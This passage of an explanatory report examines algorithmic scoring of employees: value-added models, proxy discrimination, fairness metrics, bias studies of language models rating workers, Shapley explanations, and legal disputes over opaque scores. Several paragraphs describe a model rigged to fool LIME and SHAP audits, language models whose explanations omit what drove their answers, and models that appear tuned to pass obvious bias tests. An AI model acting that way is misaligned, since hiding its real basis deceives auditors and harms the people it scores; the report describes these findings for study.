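The share of 1 to 14 per cent refers to single pupils, and a class average is more reliable. If the remaining variation is independent from pupil to pupil, the formula from the start of this section gives a class of 25 a reliability of 0.20 to 0.80. For a manager with eight employees, the same shares would give only 0.07 to 0.57. Even these figures are too high, because a lost customer or a new competitor affects the whole team at once, and such effects do not average out.

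Economists disagree about how much bias remains after the adjustments. Rothstein proposed checking whether next year's teacher appears to affect this year's scores. Since a future teacher cannot affect current scores, any apparent effect must come from the way schools sort pupils into classes, and Rothstein found such effects. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff followed teachers who changed schools or grades and found little bias in models that adjust for earlier scores. Hoffman and Tadelis applied Rothstein's check to their managers and found little sign that better-rated managers received better employees.

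Value-added models would probably work less well for managers than for teachers. A teacher gets a new class every year, but a manager may keep the same team for five years. If the model adjusts for the previous year's results, the manager's score in the fifth year leaves out any improvements made in the first four. Managers also choose many of their staff, so adjusting for the quality of the team removes the credit for hiring well. Without that adjustment, a manager who inherited good people gets credit for them.

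The model can separate a manager's effect from the team's only when one of them moves, and moves are fairly rare. At the high-tech firm, 14 per cent of managers changed location or function during the study.

The choice between survey ratings and results as the label also depends on the job. Benson and Shaw distinguish "people managers", who mainly hire, train and keep employees who work independently, from "project managers", who plan and coordinate work that a group does together. A firm can often measure the individual output of a people manager's employees, and a survey about coaching and trust covers much of what the manager does. A project manager contributes mainly to the group's joint result, which is a single number for the whole group and its manager. A firm that trains one network for both kinds of manager would be using a label that suits only some of them.

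### An experiment that could settle it

Hoffman and Tadelis describe an ideal experiment in which a firm randomly assigns managers to different parts of the business and observes what happens to the employees there. The invented firm could build on this by first collecting the usual confidential ratings and last year's team results for all 500 managers and having the network score each manager. It would then randomly move the managers between teams that do similar work, and let them hire as they normally would, because choosing people is part of their job.

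For the next two years the firm would record regretted departures and have outside assessors, who had not seen the earlier scores, judge the quality of each team's work. If managers with high ratings did better with their new teams, which took no part in those ratings, the ratings measured something the managers brought with them. If not, the ratings mostly reflected the old team, its market or luck. The same comparison would show whether past team results, or the network's score, better predicted how managers did with their new teams.

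To find out how honestly people answer when their ratings affect a manager's promotion, the firm would choose half of the old teams at random before the first survey. It would tell those teams that their answers would count towards their manager's promotion, and would keep that promise. It could then compare how well the two sets of ratings predicted later performance. With 250 managers in each half, the firm would detect a fall in the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

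Few employers would move 500 managers for research. A large company that is reorganising anyway could draw lots to decide where the managers who have to move will go, which would give a smaller sample at little extra cost.

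## Whether scores discriminate through proxy variables

A firm could fix every problem with its label and still score some groups unfairly, because some inputs are proxies, meaning they carry information about protected characteristics such as gender, ethnicity, age and disability. Employers often delete these characteristics from the data before training and call the resulting model blind to them, but a network with several proxy inputs can recover much of what they deleted.

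### How a network recovers what the firm deleted

Suppose that 300 of the invented firm's managers are men and 200 are women. The firm deletes gender but adds employment history to the inputs. Three of the inputs are more common among women:

| Input | Share of women | Share of men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few evening messages | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| A career gap | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| A period of part-time work | 40% | 10% | 4 |

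Before anyone looks at these inputs, the odds that a manager is a woman are 200 to 300, or 0.67. Part-time history alone raises the odds to 2.67, a probability of 73 per cent. For a manager with all three, the odds are

0.67 × 1.5 × 3 × 4 = 12,

a probability of 92 per cent. For a manager with none of them it is 19 per cent. The multiplication assumes that the three inputs are unrelated within each gender. In practice career gaps and part-time work often go together, so the first figure should be somewhat lower, but a real personnel file has many more inputs to combine. Postcode can reveal ethnicity in the same way where neighbourhoods are segregated, and writing style can hint at gender, ethnicity or first language.

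Nobody asks the network to guess anyone's gender. It picks up the pattern because doing so reduces its error. Suppose, as in the previous section, that teams rate women 0.1 points lower than men who manage equally well. For a manager with inputs x, the prediction with the smallest squared error is then

(rating of a man with inputs x) − 0.1 × P(woman | x).

A manager with all three inputs loses 0.092 points and a manager with none loses 0.019. The difference of about 0.07 is small, but only 0.01 points separated 50th place from 51st. The deduction might come from a unit in the network that adds up the three inputs and lowers the score when the total is high. No weight is labelled "woman", so the deduction would be hard to find by reading the weights.

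The deduction depends on a manager's record, not their gender. A man who took two years off to care for a parent and then worked part-time loses the same 0.092 points, while a woman with a conventional career loses very little.

Some proxy inputs may also be relevant to the job, and much of the disagreement is about these inputs. The firm can test whether career gaps are one of them by looking at men alone. If men with career gaps get lower ratings by the same margin, the network is probably not using the gap only as a sign of gender, but if the link disappears among men, it probably is. The check is imperfect because teams may be prejudiced against anybody who has taken time off.

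Anderson, Bjarnadóttir and Ross, in *There Are No Colorblind Models in a Colorful World*, demonstrated the problem using records of about 5,800 people in the IT department of the US Veterans Administration, roughly three-quarters of them men. They trained a model on promotions between early 2005 and early 2006, leaving out gender. When they used it to choose 10 per cent of staff for management training, it selected men at a much higher rate than women. They then added gender to the model and found that men had 23 per cent higher odds of promotion than similar women. Leaving out gender did not make the model's choices neutral, although the records are old and the model was an illustration that the agency never used.

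### What the four-fifths rule shows

In the invented firm, 36 of the 300 men and 14 of the 200 women reach the top 50. The selection rates are 12 and 7 per cent, and their ratio is

7% / 12% = 0.58.

US federal agencies published a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a markedly lower rate of favourable decisions for one protected group. The firm's ratio is well below that. It would need 18 women on the list to pass, which would give a ratio of 0.84.

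The ratio shows that the list favours men but not why. The teams may be prejudiced, the network may be penalising career gaps, or women may run departments where any manager would get poor ratings. Or the men on the list may be better managers. The gap could also be due to chance. If scores had nothing to do with gender, the list would contain 20 women on average, but it would still contain 14 or fewer about one year in 20. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes the same difficulty in tests of language models for hiring, where adverse impact ratios showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

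A ratio of 1 would not prove the scores were fair either. At the retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied, women had better performance ratings than men, so equal promotion rates could still have meant a higher standard for women.

The rule works especially badly for dismissals. Suppose the firm dismisses the 50 lowest-scoring managers, 24 men and 26 women. That is 8 per cent of the men and 13 per cent of the women, so women lose their jobs at 1.6 times the rate of men. But if the firm counts staying employed as the favourable decision, the rates are 92 and 87 per cent, and their ratio of 0.95 passes easily. A firm that dismisses people by score should compare dismissal rates.

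### Three definitions of a fair score

Researchers have proposed many statistical definitions of fairness. Three of them account for most of the argument:

- Equal selection rates: the firm selects the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: the firm misses the same share of those who would succeed in each group, and wrongly selects the same share of those who would fail.
- Calibration: people with the same score succeed equally often, whichever group they belong to. For a yes-or-no prediction, the corresponding requirement is equal precision, so that the same share of the selected people succeed in each group.

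The best-known clash between these definitions concerned COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending. As Anderson and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica showed in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as risky more often than white ones. The developers of COMPAS answered that the scores were well calibrated. Both statements can be true of the same model, as in the earlier example of groups A and B. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a formula that gives the general rule.

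Let p be the share of a group who would succeed, v the precision, and m the miss rate, which is the share of future successes that the model fails to select. Out of n people, pn would succeed, and the model selects (1 − m)pn of them. If these make up a share v of everyone it selects, it must also select (1 − m)pn(1 − v)/v people who would fail. Dividing by the (1 − p)n people who would fail gives the false-positive rate:

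FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m).

If v and m are the same in two groups but p is not, the false-positive rates have to differ, unless the model's selections are never wrong. Suppose the recorded success rate is 20 per cent for men and 10 per cent for women, with a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 for both:

| Per 1,000 people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 200 | 100 |
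| Would succeed, and selected | 120 | 60 |
| Would fail | 800 | 900 |
| Would fail, but selected | 80 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 4.4% |

The model also selects 20 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.5. The firm could raise the women's false-positive rate to 10 per cent by selecting 90 women who would fail instead of 40. But then only 40 per cent of the selected women (60 of 150) would succeed, compared with 60 per cent of the selected men. Colleagues might come to assume that a newly promoted woman is less likely to do well.

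A higher false-positive rate can help or harm a group, depending on the decision. In promotion, a false positive is someone who is promoted and then struggles, so men in this example get more undeserved promotions. If the model predicts poor performance and the firm uses it for dismissals, a false positive is a competent person who loses their job. Equal false-positive rates therefore matter more for dismissal than for promotion.

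All of this assumes that the recorded success rates are accurate, but they may come from biased labels. If women succeed as often as men but supervisors record only half of their successes, the 10 per cent is wrong, and a model calibrated to it repeats the supervisors' mistake. Selection rates are the only one of the three measures that a firm can calculate without labels, so they are a good first check when the firm distrusts its ratings, but they cannot show whether a difference is justified.

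### Remedies and their costs

Dropping the proxy inputs is the simplest remedy, but it often helps less than expected. If the invented firm removes part-time history, the probability that a manager with the other two inputs is a woman falls from 92 to 75 per cent, and the deduction shrinks only from 0.092 to 0.075 points. To remove the rest, the firm would have to keep dropping inputs, some of which help to predict good management. In Benson and colleagues' simulation, ignoring both gender and the biased potential ratings left a gap and also resulted in weaker managers. The firm also needs to keep gender in a separate file so that it can check the selection rates.

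Reweighting keeps the inputs but changes how much each example counts in training. Suppose 60 of the 300 men and 20 of the 200 women have a high survey rating, or 16 per cent of all managers. If high ratings were unrelated to gender, 32 women and 48 men would have one. The firm therefore multiplies the error for each highly rated woman by 32/20, or 1.6, and for each highly rated man by 48/60, or 0.8. Managers without a high rating get weights close to 1. The network then trains as if men and women had received high ratings equally often. However, it relies heavily on the records of 20 women, so one odd record among them can distort its predictions more. If part of the recorded difference was real, the predictions also become less accurate.

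Constrained training puts fairness into the quantity that the network minimises. One version is

L(w) + λ × (men's average score − women's average score)²,

where L(w) is the usual prediction error and the firm chooses λ. A large λ makes the averages nearly equal at the expense of accuracy, at least as measured against the existing labels. Equal averages do not guarantee equal numbers in the top 50, though. There is also a less obvious problem. If gender is not an input, the network can close the gap only through proxy inputs, for instance by adding points for part-time work. That helps men who have worked part-time and does nothing for women who never have.

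The most attractive remedy is to search for an equally accurate model with less adverse impact. Networks that start from different random weights, or use slightly different inputs, can have almost the same error and still choose different people. The firm could train 200 networks, keep those with close to the lowest error, and use the one with the most equal selection rates. Language models with similar accuracy can also differ in their answers. In a test on call-centre work, described below, GPT-5-mini on a low setting was right 81 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 79 per cent. When the researchers altered irrelevant details, GPT-5-mini changed 6 per cent of its answers and GPT-4o-mini changed 11 per cent, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a model. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several language models with a model built for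 hiring, and found that the language models classified CVs reasonably well but showed significant demographic biases.

The search needs a lot of data. The invented firm tests its network on 100 managers, about 60 men and 40 women. The ratio is 1 if the top ten include four women, but falls to 0.64 if they include three. A firm that compares 200 networks on so few people will mostly pick the one that did best by chance, so it should confirm the choice on managers whose data were not used in the search.

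Anderson and colleagues used a more direct method. They estimated how much lower women's odds of promotion were and added the difference back to each woman's score. The corrected model selected 9.3 per cent of women and 10.1 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.92. This avoids a quota, because the remaining difference reflects the characteristics of the two groups. But it assumes that the whole unexplained gap was bias, a premise they adopted for the example. They also treated men's 23 per cent higher odds as 23 per cent lower odds for women, but the equivalent figure is about 19 per cent. A correction that explicitly depends on gender can also raise legal problems.

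A firm without data scientists may leave all this to an automated tool that chooses and trains a model from a table of records. *Designing for Ethical AI* compared eight such tools on human-resources data. Four were code libraries, such as AutoGluon and PyCaret, and four had a graphical interface, such as DataRobot and Dataiku. The thesis measured differences in selection and error rates between groups, and examined how well each tool helped an ordinary business user notice and fix them. Very few tools had a dashboard for comparing groups, and most left users to find bias by themselves. The tools gave little help in detecting proxy inputs, and the code libraries were especially weak at this.

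The data in this comparison, including the 54,808 promotion records mentioned earlier, came from public sources such as Kaggle, a website where people share data sets. Shared data sets often come with little information about the employer or the collection method. They are suitable for comparing tools, but the size of any gender gap in them is poor evidence about real workplaces.

### Language models that rate people at work

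A language model can pick up on someone's background from names and ways of writing in the text it reads, even without a personnel file. Most experiments on this concern job applicants. The closest to performance appraisal is in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, by Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), who work for Observe.AI, a company that sells call-centre software.

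In one study, 18 language models marked transcripts of 3,000 real calls against yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee acknowledged the customer's concern. The researchers then changed one detail that should not matter, had the models mark the transcript again, and counted how often the answer changed.

| What the researchers changed or added | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Notes from past coaching | 16.4% |
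| Ethnicity, through name and wording | 9.7% |
| Religion, through name and expressions | 9.2% |
| Past quality scores | 9.0% |
| Formality of the employee's language | 7.1% |
| Gender, through name and pronouns | 6.8% |
| Religion, through name only | 6.3% |
| Ethnicity, through name only | 6.0% |

On a form with 30 such questions, about two answers would change if the gender were changed. Some of these changes are noise. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 5.4 per cent of its answers across all the tests, but only 1.3 per cent when nothing had been altered. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 10.9 and 9.0 per cent, so most of its apparent bias could be noise.

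Mayilvaghanan and colleagues interpret the excess over this baseline as unfairness, but the table gives reasons to be more cautious. Making the language more or less formal changed about as many answers as changing the employee's gender, so models may be sensitive to small edits of any kind. The rate also counts changes in both directions. If every change went against women, their share of "yes" answers would be 6.8 points lower than men's, but if the changes were evenly split, the averages would be the same. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, but it was also used to discard altered transcripts whose meaning seemed to have changed, which may have made its result look better.

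The clearest practical lesson is to leave coaching notes out of the prompt, which a firm can do at no expense. If it includes last year's feedback, a former supervisor's possibly prejudiced opinion can influence how the model marks this year's work. Telling the model to be fair is less reliable. Across eight models, the effect of fairness prompts ranged from raising the rate by 0.3 points to lowering it by 4.2.

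Wording had a much larger effect in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), a study of dialect. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in two versions with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English, a variety with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. Nineteen models answered yes-or-no questions about the texts or their authors. The share of "yes" answers was lower for the vernacular version by 77 percentage points on whether the tone was professional, 31 points on whether the author was hireable, and 18 points on whether the author was intelligent.

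Many employers expect standard English in formal writing, which could justify the result on tone but does not explain why the same content made an author seem less intelligent. The texts were introductions and messages, not appraisals, and the dialect grammar was probably more concentrated than in most work emails. Even so, a model that rates "professionalism" from a manager's messages could easily be rating dialect.

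When Törnberg changed only a name, the effects were small and did not all go in the same direction. All 19 models rated people with Black names more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average, but 18 also rated them less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average. He suggests that developers have trained models against the bias that is easiest to check, a lower hiring score for a Black name. If so, a firm that tests its model by swapping names will miss most of the bias.

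In a test of gender, writing style also affected models' output more than names did. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, rewrote 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that are more common in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other avoided them. Models generally answered the first version with plainer, less formal text, while adding a man's or woman's name made no difference. The study tested drafting, not scoring, and used older models. But if employees draft self-assessments with one model and the firm rates them with another, these differences in style could affect their scores.

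In most direct tests of gender bias, models favour women. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), language models reviewed human-written code and approved 70.6 per cent of women's submissions and 62.9 per cent of men's, although the code was about equally correct. Because the code was real work, this result is more relevant to appraisal than tests on made-up CVs. The gap was modest for models from Anthropic and OpenAI and largest for Llama models. Men's approval rate was 0.89 times women's, which passes the four-fifths rule, but men with equally good code would still have reason to complain.

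Evidence on age is thin and inconsistent. *BiasLab* (2026) measured how far ten models agreed with statements about the workplace, and found a consistent preference for female managers and a weak one for older workers. In a hiring experiment, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, made the effect of age on ratings 0.075 points more negative on a 1-to-10 scale. This shift is tiny, but it could matter to people near a cut-off.

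*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models penalise disabled candidates, but much less than human recruiters do. The same models favoured women and Black candidates. In one model family with fully public training data, the material used to shape the model's behaviour mentioned disability less often than race or gender. The call-centre study also tested disability, for instance by mentioning that an employee used a screen reader. The models' scores for areas needing improvement changed by an average of 3.8 points out of 100, about the same as for gender.

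Language models can rate work well when they have good information. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the same imperfect but objective data that human raters had used to judge online workers. The model was much more accurate than the people, and its ratings did not become more generous when it was told that a worker's bonus depended on them. Without objective data, its ratings were as lenient as people's. When it was told to put the worst fifth of chief executives at large American companies in the bottom band, it put 0.2 per cent of them there. These results concern accuracy and leniency, not differences between groups. A model with objective data about someone's work presumably relies less on stereotypes, and an experiment could easily check this.

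Rilke and Sliwka also found that the model's ratings were more spread out when it rated several people at once, which makes joint rating attractive to a firm that needs a ranking. But *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models show more bias against African American English when they compare texts side by side. A firm would have to test both effects on its own files before choosing a format.

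### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the inconsistency comes from the tests. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) points out that earlier studies reached contradictory conclusions even about the same models. One explanation is that a model's training may have prepared it for prompts that look like tests of bias, such as those comparing two people who differ only in race. Prompts that look more like ordinary work could then reveal a bias that the obvious tests miss.

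*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) examined this with CVs, credit files and emergency cases. In one condition, models ranked the same profile under four names associated with different races. A control condition, which the call-centre study lacked, varied only an irrelevant detail such as a hobby, to show how much rankings change even when nothing relevant differs. A third, disguised condition mixed profiles of different quality so that no single prompt looked like a test, and balanced race across the whole set. The choice of test could affect the results about as much as the demographic bias it was supposed to measure.

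A model can also give equal ratings while representing people differently internally. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured how several models with public weights internally represent a person's expertise. Gender, race and social class changed this representation even when the answers showed no gap, and when the researchers altered the representation directly, the answers changed too. Equal answers to one prompt are therefore weak evidence about how a model will respond to a different one, although these results do not establish that the models discriminate in normal use.

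### Data that would settle the dispute

Defenders of model scores argue that a firm can measure and correct proxy discrimination more easily in a model than in 500 supervisors. Critics reply that the corrections are costly and depend on doubtful labels. To decide between these views for a particular employer, researchers would need each person's protected characteristics, model inputs, model score and supervisor's rating, plus a later performance assessment by people who had seen neither the score nor the rating. They could then compare men and women with the same score. If the women did better afterwards, the score had underrated them. Repeating the comparison with the supervisors' ratings would show whether the model or the supervisors were more biased.

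The later measure exists only for people who got the job, so the firm could draw lots among candidates near the cut-off to give some people with slightly lower scores a chance. A study needs about 540 men and 540 women, more than twice the invented firm's total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as big as 12 versus 7 per cent. Ethnic minorities and disabled employees are usually fewer, so several employers would have to pool their records.

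The most useful experiment on language models would use real appraisal files, with the employees' permission. Researchers would create versions of each file that differ in name, dialect, age or a mention of disability, and others that differ only in a hobby. They would have each model rate every version several times, then report which group scored higher and by how much.

They would also have to repeat the test, because companies can change a model without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) ran the same test on five hosted models on 14 September and 18 October 2026, asking them to name sums of money for invented company founders. Four showed no significant change after a correction for the number of comparisons. For the fifth, Claude Fable 5.1, the advantage of an elite background grew by about €34,000 in those five weeks, and the effect of being female also changed.

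## Whether people can understand and contest their scores

The tests in the previous section look for patterns across hundreds of people, so they do little for one manager who thinks her own score is wrong. For example, the turnover figure for the manager in 60th place from the first section wrongly includes two retirements. Suppose it counts three departures from her team of eight instead of one. To get this corrected, she has to find out that turnover affects her score, see the figure, and persuade someone who can change the result. Opacity, which means that people cannot learn what went into a score or how the system reached it, can stop her at any of these steps.

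### Where opacity comes from

Employers often do not tell people which inputs they use. Disclosing the inputs would fix this and take little effort, because the firm already holds the records. Human Resources Director's *A layoff selection score needs an explanation someone can review* (2026) describes a hypothetical customer-support team in which one employee ranks near the bottom. The spreadsheet does not show that part of her attendance record was legally protected leave, that she handled unusually complex requests, or that two managers used different rating standards. The article also warns that software may treat a blank cell as zero by default, which can lower someone's score without anyone deciding to lower it.

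A vendor's trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the employer may not know how the product works either. Disclosure would still help, but the vendor must agree to it or a court must order it. An independent expert could also inspect the software in confidence. An employer has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it can refuse to buy a product that nobody outside the vendor may examine.

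Publishing a complex model does not make it understandable. A small network with 20 inputs and two layers of 50 units has 3,651 adjustable numbers. If the firm posted all of them on its intranet, the manager in 60th place would learn almost nothing about her score, because the effect of turnover on it depends on her other inputs. The firm could use a short formula instead, or keep the network and summarise how it calculated her score.

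Secrecy caused most of the trouble in the four disputes below, although discussions of "black boxes" focus mostly on complexity. A firm that says nobody can explain its network can still give people a list of the network's inputs.

### What a Shapley value explains

Shapley values are a common way to summarise a network's behaviour. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a network, they assign each input a share of the difference between one person's score and the average.

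Suppose the firm converts its scores to a scale of 0 to 100 with an average of 50, and one manager scores 35. For simplicity, the network has only two inputs, staff turnover and message volume. Her turnover alone would bring the score to 42, and her message volume alone would bring it to 47. To calculate the score for one input alone, the software uses her real value for that input, fills in the other with values from many other managers, and averages the resulting scores.

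The effect of each input depends on which one the software adds first:

| Order | Effect of turnover | Effect of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover first | 50 → 42, or −8 | 42 → 35, or −7 |
| Messages first | 47 → 35, or −12 | 50 → 47, or −3 |
| Average | −10 | −5 |

The explanation is therefore −10 for turnover and −5 for messages, which together account for the whole 15-point gap. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

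φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the average score when the software uses the manager's real values only for the inputs in S. With 20 inputs there are 524,288 such sets for each input, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample or take shortcuts.

These figures show how the model arrived at the manager's score of 35, but they don't show that she deserves it. If the turnover figure includes retirements, the −10 accurately describes turnover's effect on the score, but the score is wrong. If teams are prejudiced and message volume partly reveals gender, some of the −5 may be the network's estimate of that prejudice. The figures also don't show that she caused the turnover, or that reducing it would earn her ten points next year. The grocery manager in the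 first section, who lost a job over seasonal turnover, could have received a flawless Shapley explanation. It would have attributed the score to turnover and left out the season, which the chain's software didn't take into account.

Other methods can give different figures for the same score. Some remove one input at a time from the full model. In the example, that gives −12 for turnover and −7 for messages, which add up to more than the gap they should explain. Even two Shapley calculations can disagree, depending on how the software fills in missing values. If it uses values from managers who resemble the person being scored, part of the gap can be attributed to an input that the network ignores, because that input is correlated with one the network uses.

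In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods for explaining a model's predictions, using four data sets. The methods often disagreed, including about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists the researchers consulted had no agreed way to resolve these disagreements and often relied on a favourite method. An employer could therefore choose the explanation that looks best without saying anything false.

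A model's builder can also rig its explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) for two popular explanation methods, one of them based on Shapley values. Both methods test a model on invented people made by altering real records, and many of these people are implausible, like a 22-year-old with 15 years' service. The researchers built a model that recognised such records. It scored real people by race alone and invented people by a harmless input, so the explanations tended to point to the harmless input. An employee with only a printed explanation could not detect this, but an outside expert with access to the model probably could, by changing race in real records and checking the results.

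A language model will explain its rating fluently when asked, but the explanation may not describe what produced the rating. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may do better, but a firm is still safer changing a detail in the file to check whether the rating changes than relying on the model's explanation.

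Recalculating the score is often more useful for an appeal than either kind of explanation. The firm can rerun the network with one departure instead of three and see whether the manager ranked 60th reaches the top 50.

### What a challenge needs

A manager who wants to contest her score needs six things:

- The data: every input the firm used about her, so that she can spot the two retirements.
- The criteria: what the network predicts, which inputs count, and where the cut-off is.
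- A reason: which of her inputs lowered the score, and by roughly how much.
- A reviewer with authority: someone who can see the same material and depart from the score.
- Time: enough to check the records and reply before the panel meets.
- A remedy: a corrected score and a fresh decision, or compensation if the post has gone.

If one of these is missing, the others lose much of their value. A reviewer who can overrule the score but does not know how the firm calculated it has little basis for judging whether it is wrong. Even a perfect explanation, if it arrives after the promotions, is mostly useful for preparing for next year. The remedy is easy to overlook, but if another manager already has the job, correcting the turnover figure fixes the record without changing the decision.

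### Teachers who could not check their scores

Between 2011 and 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly with a value-added model. SAS, a private software company, owned the model and calculated the scores. It compared the progress of each teacher's pupils with the state average, divided the result by its standard error and sorted teachers into five bands. A result below −2 put a teacher in the lowest band, but an expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99. The model was not a neural network, so the case is mainly about secrecy.

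According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), in 2012 the school district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It never came close to that target, but between 20 and 25 per cent of those teachers left in each of three school years.

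SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to check them. Teachers got a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them, but they could not verify their own scores without the data behind all the others. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher would have had. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but would not promptly correct them, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis and might alter everyone else's results. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility".

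The teachers and their union had sued in 2014. In May 2017 the judge allowed one of their claims to proceed, which was that the district had denied them due process under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. Under earlier rulings, a teacher facing dismissal must learn the reason in enough detail to show any error. The judge relied on a case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests when the laboratory's samples had already been destroyed and could not be retested. The district replied that a hearing officer could ignore the score. The judge found that impossible to believe, given the district's target for getting rid of low scorers.

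The judge dismissed the teachers' other claims, including the claim that the scores were too poor a measure of good teaching to be rational. American constitutional law lets a public employer use an imprecise measure. The teachers therefore made progress only on whether they could check the calculation.

The two sides settled in October 2017, before a trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a panel that included teachers to advise on appraisal, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, so the settlement mainly restricts what it may do in future. According to Education Week (2017), the case was one of more than a dozen that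 teachers' unions brought at about the same time.

Few private-sector employees can use this precedent. The Fourteenth Amendment restricts public bodies, and it protected these teachers because their contracts gave them a legal claim to their jobs. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss people without giving a reason.

### Four years to learn the names of the inputs

IBM Japan announced in August 2019 that it would use IBM's AI system, Watson, in pay assessments. Watson generated suggestions for managers, who set the pay. JMITU, a union with members at the company, asked in collective bargaining which items Watson assessed and what it suggested. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* (2022) adds that the union asked for information about the data Watson was trained on.

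IBM Japan refused, and in April 2020 the union complained to the Tokyo labour relations commission, a public body that handles disputes between unions and employers. It argued that the refusal amounted to bargaining in bad faith. The two sides settled on 1 August 2024, more than four years later. JMITU's *AI不当労働行為事件勝利和解* (2024), the union's statement, lists four terms:

- IBM Japan discloses the titles of all the items that the AI considers in pay assessments.
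- It explains how these items relate to the criteria in its pay rules.
- If the union questions a member's assessment and gives specific reasons, such as a pay cut or a low rating, the company discloses as much of the AI's suggestion as is needed to resolve the doubt.
- If doubts arise later about how the AI assesses pay, the company discusses them with the union in good faith.

The first two terms provide criteria, and the third can provide part of a reason. None of the four terms covers the weights or the training data, or requires anyone to change a wrong assessment. The union says the next problem is the validity and fairness of the AI's evaluations. Only the union can use the third term, so it helps members who would be afraid to complain alone but not employees outside the union.

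IBM Japan confirmed the settlement but would not explain why it had agreed to disclosure, according to Human Resources Director's *'Remarkable': IBM Japan ordered to disclose AI's role in personnel evaluation*. The company agreed to disclosure as part of the settlement and was not ordered to do so, despite the headline. The settlement can therefore serve as a model for other agreements, but it doesn't bind other employers.

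### European rights to data and to a human decision

Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. For certain automated decisions, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Employees can make either request without a union or a lawsuit.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 still applies if a human is involved only as a token. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer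 uit* that official guidance requires someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested these rights in the Netherlands. Uber had accused several drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of four drivers got messages with no specific details, and that Uber told all four its decision was final. Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for each driver, and an earnings profile that influenced which trips each driver was offered.

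In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision that made deductions from a driver's earnings. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. The drivers appealed to get more, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of their requests in three rulings.

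The appeal court required Uber and Ola to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and the weight of each factor at an aggregate level. Metikoš reports that the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. Uber said that a team in Kraków had investigated each fraud case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found no evidence that these investigations were much more than symbolic, and noted that Uber had not heard the drivers at all. The court also rejected the companies' trade-secret argument, because they could protect their secrets without withholding everything.

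The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied for two of them, from Britain and Portugal. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union, says that Uber had supplied more information only about its human review and still argued that its security and trade secrets justified withholding the rest. The penalty was growing by €4,000 a day. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) gives the same figures. Few employees could sustain a case like this without an organisation's support.

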